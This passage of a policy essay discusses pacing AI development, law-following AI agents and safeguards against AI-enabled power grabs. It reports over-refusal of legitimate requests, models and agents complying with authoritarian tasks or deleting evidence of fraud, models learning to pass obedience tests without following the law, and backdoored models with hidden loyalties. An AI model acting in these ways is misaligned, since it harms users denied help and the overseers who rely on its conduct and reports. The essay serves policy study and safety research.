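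A law would avoid some of these problems by binding everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let the government influence the pace of development and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under that limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach powerful AI first.

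Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The company has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

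The waits would delay superintelligence less than they might seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two. Even 126 days is less than the 210 days between the government's first action against Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

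How much such a delay helps depends on how slow the checks are. Suppose the window lasts one year on average and correction takes three years, and each could end at any moment with a constant probability. Correction then comes first 25 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 3)). Lengthening the average window by 126 days raises this to about 31 percent, while halving the average correction time raises it to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but a country whose courts and legislature take years to act gains only a little from a few extra months.

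This calculation leaves out that the wait also gives evaluators a chance to examine a model before it starts shaping its successors, which is when a hidden fault would begin to spread. The rule that let Kelsey hold back thalidomide also put the check before the harm, but it gave her the authority to refuse. Two months of testing will achieve little if a company can go ahead whatever the evaluators find.

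If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, any pause will also mean that some patients die who would otherwise have been saved. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who support slowing down have to believe that the reduction in risk is worth those lives.

### Whether a speed limit would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but objects to letting Amodei set the terms, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that require audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little but could stop a smaller one from ever catching up. The country would then depend on fewer companies, and those companies would have more influence over the officials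 who regulate them.

The waiting period is a poor way to protect leading AI companies from competitors. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, it slows the leader and lets the companies behind it catch up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation should not free a company from liability. A company seeking protection would be expected to want that freedom from liability. The objection that regulation protects leading companies is stronger against the testing and auditing requirements. Legislators could reduce the danger by exempting smaller developers until their models reach the frontier, and by using public money to pay the evaluators.

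Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and that its idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks that raising other companies' safety standards does not justify drawing them into that race.

Congress could also speed up the decision instead of allowing more time for it. Kornbluh, who thinks democracy needs faster ways to control AI, recommends rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying certain untreated wastes after fixed dates unless regulators had set standards by then. Companies had previously benefited from delay, but the new law gave them a reason to want the regulators to finish. An AI law could likewise forbid the internal use of a new model until an evaluator had approved it,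 so that if the evaluator was slow, the company would have to wait and the protection would still apply. Letting a president halt training immediately would be faster still, but a president could also use emergency powers to escape the other checks.

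## Whether checks can be rebuilt for a government that runs on AI

A waiting period gives existing checks more time, but it doesn't help a check that fails because software has replaced the people it relied on. Some lawyers and AI researchers want to rebuild such checks inside the software. They think a country can stay pluralist as long as illegal orders can be stopped at many separate points, not all of which need to be human. Software may even have an advantage over officials, because a government has little control over its officials' characters but can specify how an AI agent must behave and refuse to use one that behaves otherwise.

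### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The most developed proposal is law-following AI, in which agents serve their users only within the law (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Law-Following AI*). Such an agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits its user. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit.

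AI models can already read statutes and court decisions, so nobody would have to translate the laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up the relevant law, track changes and consult lawyers about hard cases. The researchers would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law.

An AI agent would replace the official who might refuse an illegal order. This matters most in government, where suing afterwards often achieves little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison, he might have nobody to sue, because that law applies only to a "person", the agent had deceived the medical staff,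 and some states are almost immune from lawsuits. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies' agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing each agent before the government uses it in a sensitive job, and barring any that scores too low. Courts could also set aside decisions made by AI henchmen, and Congress could require government agents to run on chips that reject uncertified software. These are still only proposals, but researchers have begun to build suitable tests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) gives agents harmless-looking requests that they can fulfil legally or illegally, then compares their actions with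 a checklist drawn from European law.

### When the law is unclear

An AI agent will rarely be certain that an order is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how sure it must be before it refuses, and they accept that it should sometimes take a legal risk. One way to set the threshold is to compare the harm from the two possible errors. If obeying an illegal order does harm H, and refusing a lawful one does harm D, the agent should refuse when the probability that the order is illegal exceeds D / (D + H). If H is nine times D, the threshold is 10 percent. An agent told to freeze the bank accounts of groups that register voters should refuse on a modest suspicion, because a few days' delay does little harm. An agent told to evacuate a town before a flood should refuse only if it is nearly certain. The threshold depends on who estimates H and D, and a president would estimate them differently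 from a civil liberties lawyer.

It also matters whose reading of the law the agent uses. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions that no court shares, and thousands of copies might act on them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to be honest, so the agent could not count on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. Federal judges already do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law.

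Prediction doesn't work well for the many rules on executive power that are unlikely to reach a court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually interprets these rules, and its opinions bind the executive branch. If it declared an illegal surveillance programme lawful, an agent that deferred to it would help run the programme. An agent that refused would be overruling the president's lawyers, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle whether Congress could require agents to do that without intruding on the president's authority. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would probably say it could not. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because a president who wanted to do something illegal could first ask for a favourable opinion.

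Courts may also disagree with each other, as two did over Anthropic. If any district judge could change how every agent interprets a law, one eccentric ruling could redirect much of the government, and judges hearing such cases would come under enormous pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress already assigns certain election cases to three-judge panels. Congress would still have to decide what the agents do while the panel deliberates. Pausing the disputed action would be safest where a pause does little harm.

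An AI agent that followed the law perfectly would still assist in wrongs that courts permit. In 1942, such an agent would have enforced the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast if it had correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would uphold the policy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing law may not forbid some actions that are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents told only to stay within the law may find loopholes too complicated for people to notice, and may learn to pass tests of obedience without treating the law as a duty.

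### What current models refuse

In March 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall tested how five leading AI models respond to people who want to abuse power. *The Dictatorship Eval* used 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

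The results were much worse when Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores. Claude's refusal to improve code for finding and disrupting political dissidents was a rare exception. Hall used AI judges to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human ratings, but the contrast is too large for ordinary scoring errors to explain. This matters for government because workers are seldom told the purpose of an order. A programmer in a large agency is asked to fix a bug, and an AI agent that replaced her would get the same request.

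*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others.

| What the user wants | Average share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from one individual | 13.8% |
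| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

Encouragingly, the models became more cautious as more people stood to lose, and they refused more often when the request was set in government. But they still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. These figures don't measure obedience to the law, because the requests named no methods and a person can often take power from others legally. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed the results.

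Agents with access to real tools have behaved inconsistently. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. GPT-5.2 refused and tried to get help for an employee who might be lying injured in the basement, but other agents deleted the messages. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) found that authoritarian states could use most of the 17 models they tested for influence campaigns abroad, at least some of the time.

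Models also refuse people whom they arguably ought to help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they turned down 75.4 percent of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a model often can't verify a user's story. But Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which models were also too deferential when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's test. Models might therefore help an official maintain a system of repression but refuse to help its victims escape it.

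### An AI adviser in the Oval Office

The president may soon have an AI system of his own. Rozenshtein's "cognitive proxy" would send the president's preferences down through the bureaucracy. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects the president to gain more power from information sent up to him. DiNapoli imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on several specialised agents, perhaps one for each major department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and criticism of the president's plans. If each agent kept its data separate, facts fabricated by one would be less likely to spread to the others.

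A critical AI agent could replace the adviser who tells the president he is wrong, and it might bring him bad news that his subordinates would rather hide. But he could ignore it or have it removed. DiNapoli also worries that a model that tends to flatter its user would create a dangerous echo chamber at the top of government. There is no direct evidence yet of how a president would use such an agent, but DiNapoli cites a survey of business leaders in which 44 percent said they would override a planned decision because of an AI system's advice, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them.

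Few existing rules would restrain this model. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says the president does not have to obey. The Constitution still applies, so he could not legally use the model for searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the model's records, and Congress could make funding conditional on preserving the president's questions and the model's answers and logs. If investigators could overcome a claim of executive privilege, they would then have better evidence than aides' memories of a meeting.

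### AI for Congress, courts and reporters

Congress and the courts will struggle to check a president who has powerful AI if they don't have it too. In their May 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI naturally favours the executive because it acts as one body and has far more tasks to automate. They suggest that Congress and especially the courts may need to adopt AI faster to keep the balance.

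In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make the executive's AI agents report abuses to Congress, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. This would replace leaks and officials' cooperation, which automation makes less common. They also ask whether an AI auditor could inspect a secret system without revealing sensitive information, so that Congress could learn whether a classified programme had broken the law without learning how it worked. They pose these as questions for researchers and do not present evidence that any of the designs would work.

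Courts could start with the simpler step of more closely watching the obscure cases in which officials obey judges least reliably. An AI clerk could check thousands of cases every morning and tell judges about every deadline the government had missed. State attorneys general and reporters could use similar tools to search contracts and spending records. A president could not switch these tools off, but he could withhold the data they need. And if a court, a newspaper and the agency they were watching all bought AI from the same company, one fault or hidden instruction could affect all three.

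AI models may refuse to help reporters criticize the government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a test of ten commercial models, which refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism of restrictive governments but only 14 percent for permissive ones. The test compared different countries, so it doesn't prove that models would refuse more often as a single government became more repressive. If they did, American journalists would get less help as their need for it grew.

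Congress also needs people who can tell whether its AI is right. Its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, wrote about 750 studies for members. A new majority stopped funding the office in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year, and the Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of its work. Restoring a larger technical staff would be cheap, and it is one of the few proposals here with a long record. But the office's history shows that Congress can abolish its own expertise without a president's help.

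### Several suppliers and audits for hidden loyalties

A government that runs on one model has a single point of failure. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would replace some of the independence that armies now get from having many officers with different loyalties.

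Having several AI suppliers strengthens the check only if an order needs approval from all of their models. If three models each refuse 80 percent of illegal orders, independently of one another, an illegal order that needs all three to approve succeeds less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³). If an official needs only one willing model and can try each in turn, the order succeeds 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20 percent if there were only one supplier. Competition can therefore weaken the check, as it did in the Anthropic dispute. Officials would have permissive models to choose from. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later run of Hall's test with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The assumption that models refuse independently is also doubtful where it matters most, since all five models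 in the original test failed in the same way when the request concerned code.

Requiring several models to approve would achieve nothing if they all secretly served the same person. Forethought proposes that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it, much like a background check for a security clearance. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites as evidence of this danger an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a secret trigger. The hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training.

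Audits can succeed under good conditions. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams that could study the model's inner workings and its training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only question the model failed. Access therefore matters, and the company or agency under suspicion usually controls it. The researchers had also planted this objective for an exercise, and a chief executive with a more capable AI system could hide a loyalty far more carefully.

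### Who could take the safeguards out

All these safeguards are open to the same objection, which is that somebody has to insist that they stay in place.

| Safeguard | Who could disable it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following agents | The president, by changing models or getting a convenient legal opinion | A statute, and courts that enforce it |
| AI for Congress, courts and reporters | Officials who withhold data, or legislators who cut the budget | Judges who enforce subpoenas, and voters |
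| Approval by several models | Procurement officials, by choosing only compliant suppliers | Inspectors, and competitors who sue |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Whoever controls access to the model | Congress, by refusing to pay for unaudited systems |
| Technical staff in Congress | Congressional leaders | Members and voters who object |

The last column lists only the old checks. Courts, voters and Congress can protect the new safeguards while they are still strong, but the country needs the safeguards less then. Once those old checks have failed, a president can remove any safeguard that gets in his way. The law requiring notice to Congress did not stop the president from firing inspectors general in 2025.

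Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power, but argues that they would still greatly reduce the risk. One person could not remove all of them, and some would be harder to remove once they worked well and people understood the reasons for them. Leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

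This reply is stronger if the safeguards come before automation, because they can then help to protect themselves. Today a president who wanted to replace law-following agents with ones that would obey illegal orders would need engineers to retrain them, lawyers to approve the change and officials to buy the new agents, and any of these people could refuse or talk to a reporter. With safeguards already in place, AI agents that later took over this work would also follow the law, and would refuse an illegal order to corrupt their successors. If automation comes first, agents that obey illegal orders will build the next generation. Congress could still lawfully repeal the safeguards, and should be able to, because agents that resisted a lawful change would themselves threaten democracy.

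A president has little reason to sign a law that restrains him, but he may want one that restrains his successor. Federal civil service protections grew partly for this reason. The Pendleton Act of 1883 at first protected only about a tenth of federal jobs from political dismissal. Presidents extended it to more jobs, sometimes shortly before leaving office, which also protected their own appointees from the next administration. The protections lasted for generations, although recent dismissals show that they were never permanent. Forethought makes a similar appeal to leaders who cannot be sure who will control advanced AI, but this appeal will persuade them only while they still expect to lose elections.

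### Whether refusing models would give companies too much power

If a model refuses a president's order, it is because of how a company trained it. The democratic objection to Anthropic's refusal, that companies should not overrule elected officials, also applies to everyday requests. Hall points out that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could serve ordinary administration or a system of repression, and the model often doesn't have the information to distinguish them.

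Training can make a model's refusals politically biased. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests set in different places. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express opinions, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The study could not establish whether regulation or something else in the models' development caused these patterns. An American company could also train its models to refuse some political requests, and the government would find it harder to discipline that company if taxes on AI had become a large part of federal revenue.

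O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to company values partly for this reason. Elected legislators pass statutes, courts settle disputes about them, and anyone can read them. Companies would still do the training, so outsiders would have to test whether a model followed the law or its maker's politics. But a statute would at least make Congress, rather than the company, responsible for a refusal. Anthropic had chosen its built-in restrictions itself, and the D.C. Circuit's majority counted them against the company. If Congress required government AI agents to refuse illegal orders, the Pentagon would find it much harder to call a supplier a security risk for building in those refusals.

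Designers can also limit what a refusal does. An agent could decline a task and record its legal reasons so a judge could examine them later, without stopping anyone else from doing the task. Officials who thought the agent was wrong could ask a court to decide, or give the work to human staff. The company would have no veto over what the government does, but an official who wanted to carry out an illegal order would once again have to find people willing to help.
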